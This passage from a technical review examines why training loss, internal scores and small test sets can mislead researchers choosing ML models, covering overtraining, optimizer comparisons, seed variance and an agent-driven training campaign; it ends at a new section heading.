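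In nine of ten runs, this accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly, and none of the nine returned to its peak. The training loss kept falling and effective rank rose. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came at or after the start of the drop, as did the one with the highest rank. Choosing checkpoints this way left *R*² a median of 0.21 below its peak, no better than taking the last checkpoint. Declining runs also scored better than runs that didn't decline on most of the eleven label-free measures that Kakati tracked.

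The rank rose because each encoder's features became more evenly spread, even as the encoder lost one particular combination of the three numbers and kept the others. Effective rank measures this evenness and can't detect which information is missing.

This is good evidence that LeJEPA's loss can improve while an encoder gets worse, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice. The encoders were small, the images came from one generator, and the two views of each image shared all three numbers exactly, which is unusual. When Kakati let the shape differ somewhat between views, none of the runs declined. With the recommended weight on SIGReg, three of ten runs declined. The result is compatible with the 85% correlation, since a loss can rank finished runs well and still improve while the encoder gets worse within one of them.

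Arbel and colleagues proposed another loss with the same aim. It rewards features of one view that a linear predictor can predict from features of the other, and penalizes large features. An encoder that outputs only zeros has a loss of 0, while useful features give a negative loss. They proved that, under idealized conditions, every stable solution is a global minimum and collapse is unstable. In a run on CIFAR-10, the loss closely tracked accuracy throughout training, and on ImageNet the two were strongly correlated across checkpoints. Nobody has yet tried the loss on images like Kakati's, where researchers would know if the encoder had lost information.

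## Pretraining: lower loss without a more useful model

During pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, developers often choose between options by their loss, assuming that the model with the lower loss will also be more useful. A model can't reach a low loss by collapsing into one that ignores its input, because it would then predict the next token badly. Developers also measure the loss on held-out text, which rules out simple memorization. But people rarely want a model just to predict web text. They want it to answer questions or write code, usually after further training.

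### Lower loss usually means better scores

Loss often does predict how well a model performs on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which models with the same loss tended to do equally well on tasks, even when they differed in size or amount of training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found the same for several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. In its plot of average accuracy on five benchmarks against held-out loss, runs of every size and strategy fell on a single curve.

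They found a similar curve for harder tasks, such as mathematics and programming, but this is weaker evidence. The models' accuracy on these tasks was close to chance, so the researchers instead measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer. That measure is itself a loss, so the curve compares one loss with another.

Small differences in loss are harder to interpret. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. All the modified versions had a higher average accuracy than the baseline's 41.0%, but their ranking by loss differed from their ranking by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy, and scores on single tasks varied a lot at this model size, so the benchmark scores may have been less reliable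 than the loss.

### How often the relation supports a forecast

Developers would also like to use small models to predict how well a large one will do. The usual method assumes that

*y* = *a* e^(*cx*) + *b*,

where *y* is the task score, *x* is the held-out loss, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the small models. Lourie and colleagues looked at 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for this to work.

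Only some of the other 28 tasks count against loss as a measure of quality. On the tasks where scores stayed near chance and then rose quickly, a lower loss was still better, but nobody could have predicted the rise from the small models. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, or got worse as loss fell.

The pattern for a task can also change between experiments. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, had an irregular curve in Gadre and colleagues' data and a smooth one in another study, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes one collection of models and tasks and could be quite different for another.

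The choice of held-out text can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the apparent order reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how this affected the development of a large language model. The developers had used held-out training documents to predict the best batch size. When they halved it and adjusted the learning rate, the average benchmark score rose slightly, from 63.98% to 64.44%, though it should not have risen if the prediction was right. They then checked how well rankings by loss agreed with rankings by benchmark score:

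| Text used to measure loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web documents | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If agreement means the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary held-out loss was no better than guessing. The 94% is partly circular, because the developers chose the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

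Other researchers are trying to build better predictors of task scores. *SuperValid* (2026) generates validation text for particular abilities and reports that loss on this text tracks task scores across architectures, sizes and training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the loss on each token, along with earlier task scores, because the average loss can hide which tokens a model has learned to predict.

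### Equal loss, different accuracy

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that even models with almost identical losses can differ in usefulness. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Because they had written the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one dataset. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's features to identify grammatical categories that the rules had used:

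| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that deliberately harmed the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of probabilities had a perfect loss and the worst accuracy. The loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, but the classifier uses the model's internal features, and many different sets of features can produce the same probabilities.

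Ordinary training produced such differences too. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 points.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters hardly affect the loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it quickly. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and had a sharpness of 8.0, while the deliberately harmed one scored 50.2% and had a sharpness of 19.3. They also proved that the randomness of training on small batches pushes a model towards flatter regions once it has reached the minimum loss.

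The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. The proof covers plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate, while the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated optimizer. The harmful training may also have damaged the features in some other way and made the model sharper as a side effect. The effect was also clearest at the lowest possible loss, and models of real text are usually far from it.

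### Constant information, changing accuracy

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, ran a similar test on images. Several methods train an encoder to maximize the mutual information between its features for two parts of an image, which measures how much one set of features reveals about the other:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = E[ln(*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)))].

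An invertible function doesn't change mutual information, because anyone with its output could recover the input. Tschannen and colleagues therefore built encoders that were always invertible and trained them on the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits. The true mutual information stayed the same throughout training, so if it determined how useful the features were, training could not have made the features more useful.

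But the accuracy of a linear classifier rose during training, starting from about 85% on the raw pixels. The researchers then trained the same kind of encoder to make classification as hard as possible, and accuracy fell below that of raw pixels. Similarly, a compressed image file keeps every pixel, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its bytes.

The training curve in the first experiment rose because it plotted an estimate of the information, not the true value. The estimate depends on how well a second network, called a critic, can match each top half with its bottom half from the batch. A simple critic can do this only if the encoder arranges the features conveniently, and that arrangement probably also helps a linear classifier.

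Two further experiments support this. In the first, the simplest critic gave the best accuracy, even though one of the researchers' two estimates was lowest with it. The most flexible critic gave a higher estimate but features barely better than raw pixels. In the second, the researchers trained two types of encoder to the same estimated value. A convolutional network, which processes every small region of the image in the same way, clearly beat a fully connected one. When trained with labels, both reached about 94%.

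These experiments used only small images of digits, so they provide little evidence about how large the effect is in other settings. The main conclusion doesn't depend on scale, though, because the experiments were designed to keep the information constant.

### More pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after pretraining, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, for example to teach it to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether more pretraining always leads to a better fine-tuned model. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each.

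Springer and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It performed roughly as well as the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

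The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That isn't strong evidence against the effect, because those models had only about 430 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. However, the main result on a full-sized model then comes from one pretraining run.

#### Why longer training could make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues propose that models become more sensitive to changes in their parameters as pretraining continues. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the trained parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. When the noise was large enough, the loss on web text first fell as pretraining continued and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the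 same pattern, and on some tasks the pattern remained even when they tuned the learning rate.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula for the damage. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by a small distance *d*, the loss on the original text rises by about

½ *κd*²,

where *κ* is the curvature of the loss in that direction, another measure of sharpness. Suppose that longer pretraining lowers a model's loss from 2.65 to 2.60 but raises *κ* from 10 to 40:

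| Pretraining | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after a move of 0.05 | Loss after a move of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2.65 | 2.66 | 2.70 |
| Longer | 2.60 | 2.65 | 2.80 |

The longer-trained model is still slightly better after the small move but clearly worse after the large one. This would explain why Springer and colleagues saw the decline sooner at higher learning rates. A lower learning rate can avoid the decline, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

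Liu and colleagues found that training after the loss had levelled off made models better. Springer and colleagues reconcile this with their own result by arguing that pretraining on web text rarely converges, so the two results describe different stages of training. They also measured how much of its old ability a model lost, while Liu and colleagues measured only how well it did on a new task.

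#### Token count or learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem mostly to learning-rate decay, the common practice of taking smaller steps towards the end of pretraining. They measured sharpness at checkpoints from five language models. The developers of two of these models had kept the learning rate constant for most of the run. In both, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. At that point, SmolLM3, one of the two, also began to forget much more during fine-tuning.

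The timing is good evidence, because the developers chose when the decay would start. But Rofin and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models are also a problem for the explanation, because the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Longer runs do spend more steps at low learning rates, though, so the effects of more tokens and low learning rates are hard to separate.

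In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without learning rate decay. An 8-billion-parameter model trained without decay had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than the best model trained with it, but scored 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the advantage was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

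The best evidence that sharpness itself matters comes from Watts and colleagues. They reproduced the growing sensitivity in models with 60 million parameters, then used a training method that favours flat regions. At the same pretraining loss, the flatter models forgot less. They also applied the method to the last part of pretraining for a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, and that model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics.

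Independent support for overtraining itself is weaker. *EvoLM* (2025) found that very large pretraining budgets improved performance after fine-tuning little further and might even reduce it. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), models that had seen more tokens per parameter tended to gain less from training on newer text. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, and the models also differed in architecture and data quality. Overtraining has happened in at least one full-sized model and in many small ones, but it is unclear how often it affects the models people use.

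### Better at whole images, worse at their parts

A score on a real task can mislead in the same way as a loss if people also use the model for something else. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in an image encoder with about 7 billion parameters, trained at Meta. The encoder divides a picture into small squares, called patches, and produces one list of features for the whole picture and one for each patch. Classification uses the whole-picture features, while segmentation, which marks out the objects in a picture, uses the patch features.

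Researchers trained a model for a million steps without labels and tested checkpoints on ImageNet classification and segmentation. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation performance got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Anyone who tracked only ImageNet accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

Siméoni and colleagues found that patch features became less local during training. At 200,000 steps, a patch's features resembled mainly those of the patches that belonged with it. By 600,000 steps, they also resembled those of many unrelated patches and had grown more similar to the features of the whole image. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the part of the training loss for the whole image and the part for patches, with the first gradually coming to dominate.

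#### Anchoring the patches to an earlier checkpoint

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a loss that compares the current model with an earlier checkpoint:

*L* = ‖*XX*ᵀ − *GG*ᵀ‖².

Each row of *X* holds the current features of one patch, scaled to length 1, and *G* holds those from the earlier checkpoint. The products *XX*ᵀ and *GG*ᵀ contain the similarity between every pair of patches. Suppose two patches had the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier checkpoint, with a similarity of 0. Rotating both by the same angle keeps their similarity at 0, so it adds nothing to the loss. If they instead move to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their similarity rises to 0.96 and the loss increases. The features can therefore change without raising the loss, as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

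Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after the million steps were over, and segmentation improved within 10,000 more. In the table, the segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20k, a collection of labelled scenes:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Without anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 |
| Anchored to the checkpoint at 200,000 steps | 88.0% | 53.6 |
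| The same, with larger images for the checkpoint | 88.0% | 55.7 |

An anchor from the end of training worked less well, as one would expect if the damage was in the relations between patches. This is fairly good evidence that those relations were damaged, but weaker evidence of the cause, because the researchers did not isolate the conflict between the two parts of the loss. About two of the five points gained came from using larger images, which may have added detail instead of restoring what the model had lost.

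*HERO* (2026) applies the same remedy to an encoder for microscope images of tissue, using a checkpoint from before its patch features began to degrade, so the problem probably isn't limited to ordinary photos. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), one version of anchoring made a medium-sized model much better at matching the same point across two views but had little consistent effect on the amount of information about appearance in its patch features. In a larger model, it increased that information in the deeper layers but didn't reliably improve matching. The remedy constrains only the relations between patches within one view, so researchers still have to test other uses of the features separately.

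### When loss ranks models reliably

Loss is most reliable for comparing models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.8 per token and its tokens average four bytes of text, while model B has a loss of 2.4 and its tokens average three bytes. Model B looks better, but its loss per byte is 0.80, compared with 0.70 for model A. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses loss per byte, which corrects for the difference in token length, but only if both models predict the same held-out text. That text should also resemble what the models will be used on, and if they were trained on different data, it shouldn't favour one of them.

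The models should also belong to the same architecture family. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Tay and colleagues in which a deep, narrow model did better on tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same loss. Model size can matter too, as it did in Liu and colleagues' own experiments, although the effect may be small for models that are far from the lowest possible loss.

Even if all this is the same, fine-tuning may change the ranking. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. The version with the standard penalty had a loss of 2.609, but a version with a stronger penalty and a loss of 2.621 did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. So did a version with a loss of 2.706. Across their experiments, lower loss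 still tended to go with better results, though each group had at most ten models. Developers who plan to fine-tune can use the loss to discard poor candidates, but they should fine-tune the best few before choosing between them.

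## Choosing between two methods by their curves: schedules, seeds and small test sets

Even when a researcher only wants a low loss, comparing two loss curves can lead them to choose the wrong method. The comparison may come too early in training, one method may have had better settings, or a small gap may be due to chance.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, with ten alternatives. Developers of new optimizers had often claimed to reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the fastest alternative was 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and about 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

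### Curves that cross when the learning rate falls

Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then let it decay, often along a cosine curve:

*η*(*t*) = *η*_min + ½(*η*_max − *η*_min)(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)),

where *T* is the planned length of the run. If the minimum is zero, the rate is still at 50% of its peak halfway through and at 15% after three quarters. A checkpoint from the halfway point is therefore not the same as a finished run of half the length, whose rate would already have reached zero.

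One way to picture this is a river at the bottom of a steep valley. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the river but makes it bounce between the valley walls, which keeps the loss high. When the rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops towards the level of the river. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses this picture to explain why, in a run with a long stage at a constant learning rate, the loss began falling much faster as soon as the rate started to fall. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that the test curve closely follows the shape of the learning rate curve while the rate is falling.

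Here is an invented example of two methods whose curves cross. In each sum, the first number is the height of the river and the second is the extra loss from bouncing:

| Step | Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Full | 3.10 + 0.20 = 3.30 | 3.18 + 0.05 = 3.23 |
| 16,000 | Full | 2.98 + 0.20 = 3.18 | 3.07 + 0.05 = 3.12 |
| 20,000 | Zero | 2.93 + 0 = 2.93 | 3.03 + 0 = 3.03 |

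Method B leads for most of the run, but method A has moved further along the river and finishes 0.10 lower.

Wen and colleagues found that the curves of real optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls. They also found that changing the weight decay alone could make the loss fall faster early on and then level off too soon. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) suggests that one optimizer may lead when the learning rate is constant because it tolerates a high rate, while another gains more when the rate falls because it adapts to gradient noise.

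Comparing only finished runs avoids the problem. Researchers can also keep the learning rate constant in one long run and start a short decay from any checkpoint they want to compare, which takes less compute than training a separate model for each training length.

Mid-run rankings sometimes hold after the learning rate decays. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared different warmup lengths in a model with 100 million parameters, before and after the decay. The rankings mostly stayed the same, and where they changed, longer warmups moved up. The runs in each comparison had the same optimizer and peak learning rate, so they probably bounced by similar amounts, which would explain why the decay changed few rankings. The experiment used only one seed.

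### A badly tuned baseline

To calculate a speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses,

*L*(*D*) = *αD*^(−*B*) + *β*,

where *D* is the number of training tokens. They used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, then divided by the number that the other optimizer had used.

Loss falls so slowly with more training that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large speedup. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about 40% of the compute. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW on their smallest model, changing just the warmup and the batch size lowered its loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the same rule, this 1.1% drop corresponds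 to about 20% of the compute, which is more than the whole advantage of the best optimizers on the largest model.

Many earlier studies had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning that rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those reported for many new optimizers.

Giving both methods the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair either. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, but Lion, a fairly similar optimizer, needed about 0.6. In another test, doubling the learning rate from its best value erased one optimizer's lead over another. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003.

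In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) found that most of a new method's gain came from giving it and the baseline the same settings. The baseline was Muon, an optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes each update about equally strong in every direction. The new method was a variant of Muon that weakened weight decay as the learning rate fell. With the same settings for both, the variant's loss was 0.035 bits per byte lower, equivalent to a 1.52x speedup. After Xin tuned each method, the gap was 0.0026 bits per byte, equivalent to a 1.03x speedup.

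The shared setting had too much weight decay for both methods. The product of learning rate and weight decay was about five times too high for ordinary Muon and nearly four times too high for the variant. The variant applies only 73% as much decay over a whole run, so the bad setting hurt it less. Most of its apparent advantage came from partly correcting the baseline's excess decay.

The remaining gain seems to be real, since the variant did better with all four pairs of seeds. In a slightly simpler analysis, the gain also rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051 as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. But Xin trained the larger models with only one seed, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested.

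### Do the speedups shrink as models grow?

The fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' benchmark all worked on whole matrices, as Muon does. Their advantage shrank with model size, but follow-up studies have since found larger gains at a similar size:

| Study | Optimizer | Parameters | Speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | Best matrix-based | 130 million | Up to 1.4 |
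| Same | Several matrix-based | 300–520 million | About 1.3 |
| Same | Muon and SOAP | 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, with rescaled settings | 190 million–1.4 billion | About 1.4 |
| Same | Muon, with settings scaled as for AdamW | 1.4 billion | Below 1.1 |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026 | Muon with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2–1.3 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower loss no longer led to a better average benchmark score (66.98%, against 67.15% for AdamW). A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

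Some of this decline may have come from Muon's settings. Muon kept its advantage when Qiu and colleagues reduced the weight decay in proportion to the model's width and used a separate rule for the learning rate. Most of the advantage disappeared at the largest size when they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW. Wen and colleagues had adjusted Muon's learning rate for each model size, but did not treat its weight decay as needing adjustment.

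*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also points to weight decay. Its method, Hyperball, replaces weight decay by keeping the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. This restored much of Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters. Hyperball's curve also crosses the curve for ordinary weight decay, starting slightly behind and overtaking it as the learning rate falls.

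Bad tuning can hide a real gain as well as create a false one. The evidence about weight decay is fairly strong because two different remedies gave similar results, though Qiu and colleagues did full tuning only at 190 million parameters. For the larger models, they checked that doubling or halving the settings didn't help.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained larger models at NVIDIA, with up to 72 billion parameters, on trillions of tokens, and Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. These runs don't directly test the forecast for 7 billion parameters, which assumed a much shorter run, and NVIDIA also tested very large batches, with which AdamW performs badly. Still, the results make a general disadvantage for Muon at that scale look unlikely.

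Which method wins can also depend on the length of the run. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that some optimizers beat AdamW only for certain training lengths. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon was best in shorter runs, but SOAP and another matrix-based optimizer did better when the models trained on eight times the standard amount of data.

#### Tokens or hours

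Most of these speedups are measured in training tokens, but training time also matters to developers. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks, with five seeds each. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW was 3–7% better on language, measured by the average height of the loss curve.

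The ranking changed because Muon's updates were slow to compute. It processed data at only 34–47% of AdamW's speed, and on language its gain per token was too small to make up for this. The result applies to small models, small batches and an unoptimized version of Muon. Akhtar and colleagues cite work on a model with 8 billion parameters in which Muon's slowdown was much smaller.

The same study also measured how much performance suffers when a researcher can try only a few settings. With one setting picked at random from 23, Muon ended up 13.7% worse than its own best on average, and AdamW 7.5% worse. With ten settings, both were within 1% of their best. An optimizer that achieves the best result can therefore still be the worse choice for someone with little time to tune it.

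### How many seeds a difference needs

Even when the runs are finished and well tuned, the method that scores higher might not do so again with different seeds. How likely this is depends on *σ*, the standard deviation of the final score when only the seed changes.

Suppose a researcher trains each method *n* times, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of *σ* across runs. Each method's average score then has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*n*). To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be more than 1.96 times *σ*√(2/*n*).

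If the true difference *Δ* were exactly at that threshold, the test would detect it only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, *Δ* must be a further 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold:

*Δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*σ*² / *Δ*².

Verma uses this formula with a *σ* of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, from earlier reinforcement learning runs. The first row of the table uses that value, and the others show how much a smaller spread helps:

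| Spread between seeds, *σ* | Runs per method for a 5-point difference | For a 2-point difference | For a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 98 | 392 |
| 2 points | 3 | 16 | 63 |
| 1 point | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the researcher already knows *σ*, and estimating it takes several runs.

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, and few researchers can run anything large even 98 times. Three runs per method are a poor substitute. With a *σ* of 5 points, only an observed difference above 8 points would be significant, so a method that is really 2 points better can pass the test only if its measured advantage is at least four times its real one.

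#### Measuring the spread

*σ* varies a lot between set-ups. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models by reinforcement learning, and scores varied between seeds by at most 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and by 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. A researcher who assumed Verma's 5 points there would have planned far more runs than needed.

Researchers also sometimes measure the jitter between neighbouring checkpoints of one run, which doesn't show how much another run would differ. To measure the spread between seeds, *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints to smooth out this jitter, then takes the standard deviation across runs. Because this takes too much compute for large models, the paper proposes estimating noise from the jitter between the final checkpoints of a single run. That estimate can't replace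 *σ* in the formula, because *σ* must be measured across separate runs.

The error bar usually reported with a test score measures how much the score depends on the particular questions in the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared this error with the variation between training runs when fine-tuning a language model. The error was ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large.

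Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If both methods start from the same initial parameters and see the data in the same order, some of the random variation cancels out. The formula then becomes *n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*Δ*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference within pairs. In Xin's experiment, *s* was about 0.0007 bits per byte and the tuned gap was 0.0026, so four pairs were plenty. Loss often varies so little between seeds that researchers can detect tiny differences with few runs, whereas comparing accuracy on a small test set usually takes many more.

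### Small tests and lucky checkpoints

If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the 95% margin of error on a test of *N* questions is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

At an accuracy near 50%, this is ±16.3 points for 36 questions and ±4.4 points for 500.

Verma found out what this means in practice with the search agent. During training, Verma tested checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, and the one at step 750 stood out. Its scores fell on a larger test:

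| Dataset | About 36 questions (±16.3 points) | 500 questions (±4.4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Natural Questions | 41.7% | 35.0% |

On TriviaQA, the score fell from 24 to 20 right answers out of 36. Both drops are well within the margin of error for such a small test, so either could have happened by chance. There was also reason to expect both scores to fall, because Verma had picked this checkpoint for its high scores.

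Suppose five checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 55.6%. On a test of 36 questions, each score has a standard deviation of 8.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high, or about 65%. A researcher could conclude that this checkpoint is better than the others, when its score is only about 10 points above its true accuracy by chance. With 500 questions, the best score would average about 58%. Real checkpoints usually face the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller, but the best score still tends to be too high.

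The same thing happens whenever researchers report the best of several seeds, settings or prompts. They can avoid it by choosing a winner on one set of questions and then testing only that winner on another. In the larger test, the version of the agent that Verma had picked as best was still the best of its family, but gaps between neighbouring checkpoints mostly turned out to be noise.

#### Differences without any retraining

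Scores on a small test can vary widely even when the model stays the same. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls how a model picks its words. Accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions, and the 2023 AMC, which has 40. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

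They then retested several models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, all the improvements fell within the range of random variation in the original model's scores. These scores are therefore no evidence that the training helped, though they don't prove that it had no effect.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs of a small test. This removes most of the random variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which 30 questions the test contains, so a result on one AIME may still not hold on another. A large test doesn't protect against differences in the set-up either. The two 500-question averages that Verma could not reconcile were nearly 8 points apart, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

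### When the internal score stopped tracking the leaderboard

The more options researchers try, the more likely they are to pick one that suits the test better than the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, saw a version of this in an automated system at Amazon. AI agents repeatedly changed how a 30-billion-parameter language model was trained, to try to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles.

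In each round, eight agents started from the same training code. Seven tried different changes, and the eighth ran the original as a baseline to measure noise. A separate agent collected the results and the competition's leaderboard scores, and another used them to write instructions for the next round. Within a round, the agents compared their models by an internal test score.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
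|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the internal score predicted the leaderboard score very well. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness. They raised accuracy on these from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, and the overall internal score reached a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved.

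The system detected this because it compared the internal and leaderboard scores after every round. A second experiment, in which agents gave equation puzzles less weight in training, helped explain it. The internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse, so equation puzzles were apparently not what was limiting the model's performance in the competition.

In the instructions for round 4, the goal therefore changed from raising the internal score to finding changes that might lower it but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data and choosing checkpoints by a reweighted score. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86, one point below the best human entry and eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

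Shi and colleagues are partly right that the system made this discovery itself and changed what it counted as evidence. The agents did have to work out which puzzles were responsible for the gap between the two scores and what to try instead. But the system's designers had already given it a fixed rule to treat the leaderboard as the authority and any such gap as a warning sign.

There is fairly good evidence that the internal score had stopped being useful, since it rose by 0.09 in round 3 while the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The evidence that the new instructions helped is much weaker, because it comes from a single campaign and the leaderboard score again rose by only 0.01. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but the system used it after every round to decide what to try next. The final 0.86 may therefore be a little too high, for the same reason that Verma's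 66.7% was.

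## Runs that look stalled while the model is learning

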